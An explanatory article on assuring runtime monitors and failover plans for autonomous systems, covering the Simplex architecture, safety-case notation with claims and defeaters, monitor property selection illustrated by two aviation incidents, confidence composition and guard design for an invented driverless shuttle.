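# Safety cases and failover plans for assuring runtime monitors of autonomous systems

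## What a runtime monitor, a failover plan and a safety case are

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a machine's main control software (the primary function), its inputs or its surroundings while the machine operates, and signals when a stated condition no longer holds. Engineers add one to autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots whose primary function is too complex to verify in full. When the monitor signals, control passes to a backup function, a simpler and more trusted behaviour such as braking to a stop; this transfer is called a failover. The failover plan, written at design time, specifies the triggers, switching rules, backup behaviours and safe end states. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers assemble it before deployment, and a regulator or another independent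 party then judges it.

### Why complex control software resists verification

Verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. Assurance is the justified confidence that this work produces. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) ranks these activities and certification as the largest barriers to autonomous control in passenger aircraft, road vehicles, medical devices and nuclear plants.

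The methods work fairly well for conventional software because engineers know how the program works. They can trace each piece of code to a requirement and test it against that requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, whose behavior depends on millions of numerical weights set during training. No engineer can tell from those weights why the network takes one shape for a cyclist and another for a shadow. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel, a change imperceptible to a person, drastically altered a network's output.

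Testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates required of the most critical systems. Civil aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take around a billion hours of operation, or 115,000 years according to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). A thousand vehicles running day and night would still need more than a century, and each retraining of the network would cast doubt on the earlier results.

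Mathematical proof currently works little better. Researchers have built tools that prove properties of neural networks, but Bansal and colleagues judge that these tools do not scale to the large networks in modern driving software. A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, conclude that engineers of self-driving cars have to treat the learned components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside at runtime. The problem is older than machine learning. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump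 as a whole must be certifiably safe whatever the patient does.

### The monitor, the switch and the backup

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a NASA memorandum with recommendations for civil aviation, defines runtime monitoring as observing a running system, its functions or its environment. It defines runtime assurance (RTA) as monitoring combined with whatever the monitor triggers, such as a recovery, a failover, an alarm or a shutdown. Much of the literature uses the two terms interchangeably, but the distinction affects what must be proven, because even a monitor with flawless detection can't prevent an accident if the response it triggers fails.

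One pass through the loop starts with the inputs. An input-assurance function confirms that the monitor and the backup receive trustworthy data, and that each stream reaches the function it is meant for. The monitor then evaluates its condition. Depending on the design, the condition may concern the inputs of the primary function, its outputs or its internal computation. The switching logic uses the result to select a source. As long as the condition holds, the primary function's commands go through to the brakes, motors or control surfaces. Once it fails, the switch disconnects the primary function and engages the backup, which acts to keep the system safe, often with reduced capability. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, the command that reaches the machine is

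u_act = u_b if the monitor signals, and u_act = u_des otherwise,

where u_des is the command the primary function proposes and u_b is the backup's command. Some designs correct the proposed command by the smallest safe amount instead of replacing it. In either case the monitor has to signal while the backup can still succeed, which makes the choice of switching condition a problem in its own right.

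The pattern goes back to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, which was first meant to make software upgrades safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes plants and defence systems that kept outdated software because a bug in a new version could stop production or cause a disaster. The usual protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output. But identical copies share the same design errors, and voting also created an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, the old majority outvoted any improvement, but if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version made the system fail.

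Simplex replaced identical copies with programs that could behave differently as long as each met the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare these programs to an airliner's pressurised cabin and its oxygen masks: passengers prefer the cabin air, but both keep them alive. Where the physical equipment could not simply fail safe, all communication between the new software and the outside world passed through a trusted safety unit, which the software could not bypass. The team demonstrated this with a computer-controlled inverted pendulum, inviting the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran, even with bugs, and found that the changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it.

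Sha later called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explained it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting routine correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items. They then check that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow routine sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast routine does.

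Control systems are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha therefore lets the system execute a command of unknown quality, provided that the simple controller can keep the machine stable from the resulting state. Sha finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller based on control laws developed for the 747 and used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

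Runtime assurance appeals to developers of learned software because the safety case attaches to the checking mechanism, so a team can retrain or replace the learned part without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this separation, and warns that nobody had stated precisely when it holds and that a widely used certification pattern violates the conditions. One intuitive reason for caution is that a retrained controller may make different mistakes in different places, and tests of the monitor against the old mistakes may reveal little about how it handles the new ones. Standards bodies and researchers also disagree on how far runtime assurance may stand in for assurance of the primary function.

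### An example: the driverless shuttle

In an invented example, a driverless shuttle carries passengers along a fixed urban route at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second. Its primary function is a learned controller that interprets data from cameras and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and decides how to steer, accelerate and brake. The runtime monitor contains no machine learning. It uses geometric rules to group the LiDAR returns into solid objects, and it signals when an object is in the shuttle's path and the controller is not responding to it. The backup function is emergency braking in the lane. The failover plan ends with the shuttle at a standstill, which road-automation engineers would call its minimal risk condition.

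Perception Simplex, a research design that Bansal and colleagues extend, is a close real counterpart. It pairs a learned driving layer with a classical LiDAR obstacle detector and uses a full stop as the override. Because the detector follows fixed geometric rules, its designers could derive when it is guaranteed to find an obstacle. An obstacle at distance x must have a height y that satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm, so more distant obstacles must be taller. To rely on this guarantee, a vehicle must be able to stop within the guaranteed range, which sets a provably safe maximum speed. No comparable formula exists for a large neural network. However, the guarantee covers only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and the override can slow the vehicle even when the learned layer has made no error.

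### Why the mechanism itself needs assurance

Adding a monitor and a backup does not by itself make the shuttle safer, because they can create new hazards. If the monitor mistakes a plastic bag for a solid object, the emergency stop may throw a standing passenger to the floor or cause the car behind to hit the shuttle. Brat and Pai write that before anyone deploys a runtime assurance scheme, there must be reason to trust that it is fit for its purpose and introduces no hazards of its own. They ask that the scheme be simpler to specify and validate than the system it observes, that engineers can verify its implementation, and that it not interfere harmfully with the rest of the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise say that guards add complexity and new hazards, so the safety case needs separate parts for the checking and for the remedy.

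A short theorem from Bansal and colleagues shows where the burden of proof ends up. They prove that their system always selects a safe action, whatever the learned layer proposes, given three assumptions:

- Any action that passes the safety layer's check really is safe.
- The system starts in a set of states from which the safety layer always has a safe action available, and that action keeps the system inside the set.
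- The safety layer operates within the limits for which its designers established these properties.

The proof is short. Every action the system can select has either passed the check or comes from the safety layer, and the assumptions make both kinds safe. A major advantage of the approach is that it assumes nothing about the quality of the learned layer. The hard part is showing that the assumptions hold. For the shuttle, this means showing that the LiDAR detector misses nothing that matters, that braking works from every state the shuttle may enter, and that the weather and road surface stay within the conditions the designers considered.

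Running a monitor in service is not enough to establish that trust. A monitor that misses an obstacle sends no signal, just like a monitor with nothing to report, so the two cases look the same in normal service. The error may not become visible until a crash. Confidence in the monitor has to be established beforehand, through analysis, proof and testing.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, developers set out why they are confident in a particular system, making their claims, evidence and argument explicit so that others can examine them. The approach grew out of British inquiries into petrochemical disasters. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, contrasts it with certification by standards, which prescribe processes and evidence but leave largely implicit what the evidence is supposed to show. The aviation software standard DO-178B, for example, requires a rigorous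 form of test coverage without making clear whether the results are evidence of thorough testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions. Prescribed methods can work very well where technology changes slowly and experience has shown that they work, but they suit novel systems less well.

A common notation for safety cases is Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use it in safety-case templates for autonomous systems, which the consultancy Adelard produced for the British defence laboratory Dstl. A claim is a statement that the system or one of its parts has some property. "The shuttle is adequately safe" is too vague to test directly, so the developers break it into sub-claims until evidence can support or refute each one. Evidence is factual material such as trial records or a completed proof. An argument is the reasoning that links evidence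 or sub-claims to the claim above them. A claim that the developers make without justification is an assumption.

The notation has two further elements, both aimed at weak reasoning. A side claim justifies why the evidence or the sub-claims are enough. A defeater is a stated reason for doubt, which the developers must answer or record. In miniature, with invented evidence, one fragment of the shuttle's case might read:

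- Claim: the monitor detects every stationary obstacle in the shuttle's lane in time for the shuttle to stop.
- Evidence: in 2,000 track trials with staged obstacles, the monitor signalled in time on every occasion.
- Side claim: the staged obstacles and conditions are representative of those on the route.
- Defeater: all the trials took place in dry weather, and heavy rain can weaken LiDAR returns.

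The argument is the step from the trials to the general claim, and it depends mostly on the side claim. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that authors often leave side claims out of their diagrams for brevity, although a real case would have to state and justify them.

The rain objection is an undercutting defeater because it gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing it to be false. A log of an obstacle that the monitor missed would be a rebutting defeater, because it supports the opposite conclusion. The developers could answer the rain objection with wet-weather trials. They could also exclude heavy rain from the operating domain, the conditions they design the shuttle for, but they would then need a reliable way to keep the shuttle out of heavy rain. Assurance 2.0, the version of the method that Bloomfield and Rushby advocate, includes a deliberate search for defeaters. *Automating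 Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that defeaters may challenge claims, arguments or evidence, and that looking for them counters authors' tendency to notice only what supports their case.

For the shuttle, the claim at the top is that the learned controller, the monitor and the braking system together are acceptably safe on the route. Five claims have to hold beneath it:

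1. The monitor checks the right property. An object in the lane is an obvious choice, but a child about to step off the kerb is not yet in the lane.
2. The monitor detects violations of that property reliably enough, across the whole operating domain, and without so many false alarms that emergency stops become a danger themselves.
3. The handover happens in time. Each tenth of a second of delay costs the shuttle about 1.4 metres of road before braking begins.
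4. The backup is safe. Emergency braking has to work from any state in which the monitor may call for it, and a standstill in the lane has to be an acceptable place to end.
5. The combined risk is acceptable, once the calculation includes common-cause failures, in which a single event, such as dirt on a LiDAR unit that both the controller and the monitor use, disables or misleads two supposedly separate components.

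## Choosing what the monitor should watch

The first of the shuttle's five claims is that its monitor checks the right property. A monitor detects danger indirectly, by checking a property that its designers expect to hold when, and only when, an accident is likely. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use "fidelity" to mean how well such a property matches the event it stands for.

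Fidelity is separate from the quality of the monitor's code. If the condition is a poor sign of danger, even code proved correct will miss dangerous situations or signal in safe ones. Littlewood and Rushby see little point in demanding near-perfect code for such a condition. They also argue that no condition can be perfect in the way that a short program can. A condition is a model of the outside world. It fits some situations better than others and depends on fallible sensors. The shuttle's condition, an object in the path that the controller ignores, fits a parked car well and a drifting plastic bag badly. Developers therefore have to estimate fidelity as a rate, separately from the probability that the monitor's implementation contains a flaw.

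### Taking properties from the safety case

Rushby argued in 2008 against taking a monitor's conditions from the requirements document of the component it watches. Developers of flight-critical software test it so thoroughly against its requirements that it rarely violates them, so a monitor for those requirements would have almost nothing to detect. When certified software contributes to an incident, the fault often lies in the requirements, and a monitor derived from them would have the same fault. Some failures also exist only at the level of the whole system, where every component meets its specification but the aircraft is still in trouble.

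Rushby's alternative is to monitor the claims and assumptions of the safety case. Component requirements mostly describe tasks, such as opening a valve when a tank falls below a set level. A safety case also describes conditions that must remain true, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel among the tanks. Rushby writes one step of such a case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

Developers can write a safety argument in the form "given the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the design S satisfies the requirement R." They must then state their assumptions, and each one becomes a candidate for monitoring. A violation of R is direct evidence of trouble, but the system may still be safe when an assumption is violated, because this means only that the argument for R no longer applies. The response can therefore range from a log entry to immediate recovery.

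If the safety case is sound, its claims hold and the monitor never needs to act. Littlewood and Rushby accept this, but say the monitor is there in case the safety case is flawed. The monitor is even easier to justify when the primary function is learned, because the evidence for the safety case's claims is then weaker.

One technical limit of the proposal is that a monitor can enforce only properties of the form "something bad does not happen". It cannot enforce "the pumps will eventually move fuel", because however long the pumps have been idle, they might still move fuel later. Adding a deadline solves this problem, because a monitor can detect a violation of "the pumps run at least once an hour".

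The other limit is that some assumptions are not observable. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched wildly after its air-data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, when the restart procedure assumed at most one. Rushby notes that a monitor could not simply have checked this assumption, since identifying faulty components is the hard part of fault tolerance. One fallback is to record how the software behaves in testing and flag departures from that pattern in service. But a departure may only reflect a harmless situation that nobody tested, so logging it is often better than acting on it.

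### G-VATL: plenty of fuel in the wrong tanks

On the night of 7 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340-600, registered G-VATL, left Hong Kong for London with 311 people on board. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007) gives the British investigators' account. The aircraft has eight fuel tanks. Each of the four inner wing tanks feeds one engine, and two control computers refill these tanks from the other four. Each computer assesses its own health, and the healthier one acts as master while the other stands by.

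About three hours into the flight, at 19:34 UTC, the master computer lost the outputs that command the pumps and valves and those that send warnings to the cockpit. It remained master, possibly because earlier faults had left the standby computer with a worse health grade. No more fuel reached the inner tanks. The pilots' display still showed the correct total fuel quantity, which was enough to reach London. The pilots opened the detailed fuel page six times, for no more than about 12 seconds each time, and did not recall seeing an amber warning on it.

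At about 03:28 engine 1 lost power. Several minutes later engine 4 began to run down, and the commander kept it running by opening the valves that connect the engines' fuel supplies. Tanks 1 and 4 were empty, but more than 25 tonnes of fuel remained on board. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed on three engines without injuries.

The aircraft had a backup warning from separate units, which measured the fuel in each inner tank and signaled a low level at between 704 and 840 kg. Tank 1 was losing about 1,000 kg every half hour, so this signal would have come 20 to 25 minutes before the engine stopped. But the flight warning computers ignored it unless both control computers had failed, and one of them was still sending data. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because the control computers had more sensor data and could judge fuel levels more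 accurately. If so, the designers compensated for a weak property by making the monitor depend on the system it was supposed to check.

Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored the distribution of fuel instead. A low tank is a late and ambiguous sign that the fuel system has malfunctioned, whereas a bad distribution appears early and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. It did appear early in Barnett's timeline, where tank 1 fell below its refill level at 19:41 with fuel still in the centre tank, more than seven and a half hours before the engine lost power.

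The same timeline also shows that a better property would not have been enough, because the signal needed its own route to the pilots. The control computers already contained a check of this kind, which should have produced a transfer-fault warning at 19:41. Barnett concludes that the master computer was probably still generating warnings but had no working output to send them through. Barnett recommended that the backup signal trigger a warning whatever the state of the control computers, and Airbus changed the wiring and software to allow this. European rules at the time required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters but not on large airliners.

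### Flight 903: a true reading judged implausible

On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300, Flight 903 from Boston to Miami, levelled off at 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach. The pilots believed the autothrottle, which adjusts thrust to hold a chosen speed, was engaged, but it was not. The aircraft slowed from an intended 210 knots to about 170 and stalled. It rolled to extreme angles in both directions and lost more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured.

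During the upset, the main flight displays disappeared for two to three seconds, and only the standby instruments still showed attitude, airspeed and altitude. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest". NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, explains the cause. The computers that drive the displays monitored how fast the flight data changed. If the roll angle changed by more than 40 degrees per second, they treated this as a sign of unreliable data, reset themselves and ran a self-test. This was meant to keep false readings from the pilots, but the flight recorder showed that the aircraft really had rolled that fast.

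Littlewood and Rushby call the monitor's action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect", because the monitor did what its designers had specified. The error was to treat a high roll rate as evidence of bad data. That inference is probably right nearly every time in a routine airline flight, but it is probably wrong in a stall, when pilots most need their instruments. An average over all flights would have made the property look excellent and hidden how poorly it worked in a stall.

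The incident is evidence that the monitor created a hazard, but not that it caused the accident. In its final finding, NTSB (1997) does not cite the blank displays and attributes the accident to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed and use proper stall recovery techniques, with their misuse of the autothrottle as a contributing factor.

The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent such resets during an upset. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that the available data could support a much better property to monitor, and conclude that this kind of monitor was probably the wrong solution. Their alternatives include checksums, which are values computed from a message and used to detect corruption directly, without judging how an aircraft can plausibly move.

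The two incidents also differ in the consequences of a false alarm. An unnecessary low-fuel warning gives the pilots a checklist to work through, while an unnecessary reset takes away their instruments. A property may be good enough to trigger the warning but far too unreliable to trigger the reset, so designers have to choose the property and the response together.

### Deriving monitors by challenging each claim

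Rushby's proposal identifies a source of properties but gives no procedure for turning a large safety case into a list of monitors. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, provide one. They object that developers usually rely on engineering judgement, or monitor whatever data happen to be available. Their worked example is the object detector of a self-driving car, and the method runs as follows:

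1. Take one element of the finished safety case, such as a claim, an assumption or a piece of evidence. In the example, the developers claim that the detector meets its safety requirement.
2. Ask what could foreseeably make it false in operation, and write the answer as a challenge: "The performance observed in operation does not satisfy the requirement."
3. Identify the counter-evidence that would support the challenge. Here it would be measurements of the detector's performance in service.
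4. Specify what to monitor, the criterion for judging it and the trigger. The example monitors missed pedestrians across the whole fleet, counts them per 1,000 miles, and triggers when the rate exceeds the rate in testing by 10%.

The same questions produce very different monitors for other claims in the safety case. The developers claim that the test vehicle represents the real one. A new sensor or processor could make that false, so they need to know about every modification. They also claim that the tests covered the operating conditions, so they compare the light levels, surfaces and colours in the camera images with those in the test data. An unapproved software version or a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration also triggers a monitor.

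The 10% threshold is deliberately set to give early warning. The detector comfortably exceeded its requirement in testing, so after a 10% deterioration it would still meet the requirement, but the test evidence would no longer describe the vehicle on the road. Such a small change is hard to detect. If the detector missed one pedestrian per 1,000 miles in testing (an invented figure), the fleet would have to drive roughly 400,000 miles before a 10% rise in the miss rate stood out clearly from chance. Counting misses also requires a second source of information, because a car that misses a pedestrian has no record of the miss.

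When a trigger fires, engineers assess which claims it affects. They may record a rebuttal, for example that other sensors compensate for the weaker detector. Otherwise they restrict the vehicles' speed or routes, or in an extreme case ground the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use "monitor" broadly, to include maintenance records and bug reports as well as software on the vehicle. Many of their monitors protect the validity of the safety case over weeks or months and could never trigger emergency braking. A developer who wants a monitor that acts while the vehicle is running has to select the challenges to the safety case that need a response within seconds.

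The method's main advantage is that every monitor traces back to a claim, so a reviewer can see which claims have no monitor. But it finds only the challenges that somebody foresees. On the A340, an analyst would have had to question the assumption that a control computer that was still sending data could also deliver its warnings. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with simplified examples. They leave it to later work to evaluate the method in service and to argue that a given set of monitors is sufficient. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), which concerns metrics that track whether a safety case remains valid in use, reports no earlier published pattern for arguing from such monitors.

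### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Assumptions are especially important to monitor where developers have proved something about a model of the system, because the proof doesn't cover a vehicle that violates them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) includes assumptions among the properties that engineers can turn into monitors, but cautions that not every verified property can be monitored directly. Most monitors also give only a yes-or-no answer, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out, which is poorly suited to a condition that the vehicle can only infer.

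Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose to estimate the probability that each assumption holds. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed by sonar and avoids obstacles. They verified a mathematical model of the vehicle, but its perception network was too complex to include, so they assumed that its errors stayed within bounds. The proof needs six assumptions:

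- The vehicle's current state is one from which the verification succeeded.
- The vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- The measured distance to an obstacle is accurate to within a set error.
- The measured distance and heading relative to the pipeline are accurate to within a set error.
- The detector misses no obstacle.
- The detector reports no obstacle that is not there.

Which of the six assumptions matter depends on whether the detector reports an obstacle. The assumptions about obstacle distance and false reports matter only when it does, and the assumption about missed obstacles matters only when it doesn't. A monitor that required all six to hold at every moment would signal too often.

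The third assumption shows why the monitor has to work with probabilities. It states that |D_T − D_O| ≤ ε, where D_T is the true distance to the obstacle, D_O is the distance the detector reports and ε is the permitted error. The vehicle has no access to D_T, so the monitor has to infer the size of the error from indirect signs, such as the network's confidence. These signs are related. Murky water, for example, can cause missed obstacles, false detections and wrong distances at the same time, so the team would model all the assumptions about one component jointly.

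Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) combined such estimates and tested the result in a fuller study, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. They first calibrated each monitor so that when it gives a confidence of 0.9, the assumption holds about 90% of the time. The simplest way to combine two confidences is to multiply them, which is exact if the assumptions hold or fail independently. Otherwise, the error depends on the values. With two confidences of 0.9, the true probability that both assumptions hold is between 0.8 and 0.9, so the product, 0.81, is off by at most 0.09. With two confidences of 0.5, the true probability can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so the product, 0.25, can be off by as much as 0.25.

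For the underwater vehicle, the team used two monitors. One tracked the vehicle's state, and the other tracked how well its motion matched the model. The table shows how well each estimate predicted whether the vehicle would stay safe, averaged over 20 runs. The average error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes. The largest overestimate matters more for safety because it measures how falsely reassuring an estimate can be.

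| Estimate | Average error | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better single monitor | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Weaker single monitor | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product of the two | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.079 | 0.143 |

Multiplication barely improved the average error over the better single monitor, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. The gain was much clearer in the team's other test, a simulated car climbing a hill, where the error fell from 0.241 for the better monitor to 0.129. On average, squaring the product removed the overestimates for the underwater vehicle, but it made the estimate so pessimistic that the average error more than doubled. Logistic regression, a statistical method that learns how to weigh the two monitors, had the smallest average error, but it needs data recorded from both monitors together.

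Even an accurate estimate does not determine when to hand over control. A violated assumption invalidates the proof, but the vehicle may still be safe, so failing over at every drop in confidence could cause many needless interventions. Ruchkin and colleagues' position paper leaves open how the vehicle should react.

### Two claims from the shuttle's safety case

The method of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy can be tried on two claims about the invented shuttle. The numbers are illustrative.

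| Step | Claim about detection | Claim about braking |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The LiDAR detector finds every relevant object in the lane within 40 metres. | Emergency braking from 50 km/h stops the shuttle within 25 metres. |
| Challenge | Rain or dirt has weakened the LiDAR returns. | The road is more slippery than in the braking trials. |
| Counter-evidence | The LiDAR no longer registers objects known to be there. | The grip between tyre and road is too low. |
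| Monitor | Returns from surveyed lamp posts along the route | Temperature, rain and wheel slip, combined into an estimate of grip |
| Trigger | Three posts in a row missing at 40 metres | Confidence in sufficient grip below 95% |
| Response | Slow down, or end the service if the range keeps falling | Slow down |

The fixed route makes the detection claim fairly easy to monitor, because the shuttle passes the same posts on every trip. The property still has imperfect fidelity. A parked lorry can hide several posts, which would cause a false alarm. A LiDAR that registers a tall metal post may also miss a small dark object, so the developers would need trials that measure how well detecting the posts predicts detecting such objects.

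The braking claim depends on the friction coefficient μ, which measures the available grip. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so stopping from 50 km/h within 25 metres requires a μ of about 0.4, even if the brakes act immediately. No sensor on the shuttle measures μ directly. Ordinary stops reveal little about it, because a gentle deceleration of 1 metre per second squared needs a μ of only 0.1. The shuttle could therefore have stopped smoothly at the last bus stop even if the road is too slippery for emergency braking. A hard test stop would reveal more, but it could injure standing passengers.

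The monitor therefore has to infer grip from indirect signs, and its designers have to check those signs against measured braking distances on dry, wet and icy surfaces. The response also has to allow for error in the estimate. An emergency stop would be a poor choice because it relies on the grip that is in doubt. At 30 km/h, stopping within the same 25 metres needs a μ of only about 0.14, so slowing down early makes the claim hold again on most surfaces, and a false alarm delays the passengers by a few minutes.

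## Arguing that the monitor is adequate

Even a well-chosen property gives no protection if the monitor fails to detect violations, so the safety case must also argue that the monitor is adequate. One of the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues outlines such an argument for a subsystem with three parts: a machine-learned sensor that recognises objects, simpler runtime monitors (called "guards" in the template) that check for signs of trouble, and a recovery function that responds.

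### The top claim and its side claim

The top claim is that the subsystem as a whole has the safety property the vehicle needs from it. Three claims support it:

- The learned sensor meets its object-recognition requirements.
- The guards detect when the system may be about to leave its permitted operating envelope.
- The recovery function then brings the system back inside the envelope.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider this structure unremarkable. Most of the reasoning is in the side claim, which states that the sensor, guards and recovery function together produce the required property. It needs its own justification because the three supporting claims can all be true while the top claim is false. Suppose a sensor meets a requirement to miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, a guard reliably detects darkness, and braking always works. If the sensor misses pedestrians mainly when the sun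 is low and bright, the guard does not signal in those conditions and the vehicle does not brake for the pedestrians it misses. The side claim therefore has to relate the guards to the ways this particular sensor fails, and to cover common-cause failures, such as corrupted data that causes errors in both a sensor and a guard.

The template leaves the recovery claim undeveloped. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that recovery runs on conventional software, for which engineers already have assurance methods. But Goodloe (2016) warns in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that in many domains a trustworthy recovery manoeuvre may be as hard to build as the autonomous function.

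### Environment, health and behaviour guards

An environment guard checks whether the sensor is working in conditions like those in its training data. A simple instrument can detect large differences, as when a photocell detects that it is too dark to fly a drone. Detecting subtle differences takes several measurements, which the guard has to combine before they go out of date.

One such measurement is a confidence score that the network learns along with its main task. During training, the network outputs a prediction P and a confidence c, and the training procedure scores the blend cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer. A low c moves the blend towards T, which improves the score when P is wrong, but the procedure also penalises a low c. The network therefore learns to output a low c mainly for inputs it is likely to get wrong.

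A health guard checks for signs that the learned component is under stress. One method makes many copies of an input with small random changes, concentrated on the features that most influence the result, and counts how often the network's answer stays the same. If 60 of 100 altered images still yield "pedestrian", the confidence is 0.6. The method treats the network as a black box, so developers can keep using the method when they update the network. But the method makes a poor environment guard, because a network may give the same wrong answer for every version of an unfamiliar image.

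A behaviour guard compares the system's inputs and outputs with known limits, which may vary with conditions, such as a maximum safe speed that depends on the weather. The guard is hard to specify where nobody can define normal behaviour, and it does not detect errors that stay within the limits. For example, a range check would accept a network's distance estimate that jumps from 20 to 30 metres between frames if both values are plausible.

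Since each kind of guard has blind spots, the template includes a further side claim to justify combining them. Bloomfield and colleagues support this claim with modelling and analysis, and show how the argument grows when challenged. If a reviewer doubts that the model matches reality, the developers have to add claims and evidence about the model.

The invented shuttle's obstacle monitor is a behaviour guard because it compares the controller's response with the objects the LiDAR detects. The check on surveyed lamp posts works as an environment guard for the LiDAR. The shuttle has no health guard, so its developers would have to explain why the other two are enough.

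### Why the guards contain no machine learning

Bloomfield and colleagues restrict machine learning to the sensor because the safety case requires more confidence in the guards than in the sensor, and a learned guard might be impossible to verify. For aviation, Brat and Pai similarly require that the assurance of the monitor and backup match the severity of the worst outcome they exist to prevent and be at least as high as the monitored system's.

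A guard that uses a learned confidence score is not fully separate from the network it checks, because that network produces the score. A rule such as "signal if c is below 0.7" is easy to verify, but the value of the score c is not. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such a score alone would probably not make a monitor different enough from the sensor. They suggest that teams that still use machine learning in a guard either choose a verifiable algorithm or argue that the guard is reliable enough, rather than that it is correct.

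### Four defeaters and the evidence that would answer them

The template lists defeaters from workshops with British defence bodies and outside experts. It gives a brief mitigation for each, which developers have to turn into specific evidence. The figures in the following examples are invented.

One defeater is that nobody has properly validated the confidence measures. Researchers have proposed more than 50 for a single task, estimating depth from stereo images, and their outputs may not be comparable. Bloomfield and colleagues call for independent review and analysis. The most direct evidence would come from recordings that the developers didn't use to train the network or set the threshold. If the sensor misses 200 pedestrians in these recordings and its confidence falls below the threshold for 150 of them, the developers have to account for the other 50 in the safety case, perhaps with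 another guard. They also have to recalibrate the threshold whenever they retrain the network.

A guard may also reach the right result too late. Developers can address this by measuring the longest time a check takes on the vehicle's own computer while all the other software is running. An average would hide the rare slow check, and a LiDAR monitor may well be slowest in a crowded street, where the shuttle needs it most. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest simplifying the guard, or adding an alert for when it has trouble meeting its deadlines. An alert helps only if the failover plan specifies a response to it, such as slowing down.

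A monitor can endanger people by intervening unnecessarily as well as by missing hazards. The template treats these two problems as a single defeater, which makes sense because adjusting a threshold to reduce one usually worsens the other. It calls for a system-level analysis of the trade-off, with simulation early in the design. The shuttle's developers could also run recordings of 10,000 km of uneventful driving through the monitor. Every alarm would be false, and the developers could work out how an emergency stop would have affected the passengers and the traffic behind. The recordings would not show whether the monitor misses hazards, so the developers would also need trials with staged obstacles.

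The fourth defeater is that testing leaves parts of the permitted envelope uncovered. The template's answer is more testing, but the added tests need to cover different conditions, since thousands of trials with parked cars reveal little about how the monitor handles a small child. Developers could divide the operating domain by object height, distance, light and rain. Five levels of each give 625 combinations, and a record of the untested ones shows where to test next. Simulation can cover some of them, but doubt about its realism is another defeater, which developers could help to answer by repeating a sample of the simulated runs on a track. Where no test is practical, they can narrow the claim to exclude the untested conditions.

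Attackers could also exploit a guard. Bloomfield and colleagues describe inputs designed to push a confidence score out of range so that the vehicle keeps dropping into a degraded mode. They leave most security questions outside the template and describe the systematic search for defeaters as a research problem. A developer who answers every listed defeater therefore cannot claim that the list is complete.

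### Three questions about a monitor's software

The template relies mostly on conventional evidence for the guards' software, such as design documents and test reports. When a guard is short and contains no machine learning, engineers can provide stronger evidence by writing its condition in a formal language and generating the code automatically. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether such a monitor's specification is valid from whether the code implements it, in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. A further question is whether the monitor still works, and does no harm, once it is installed.

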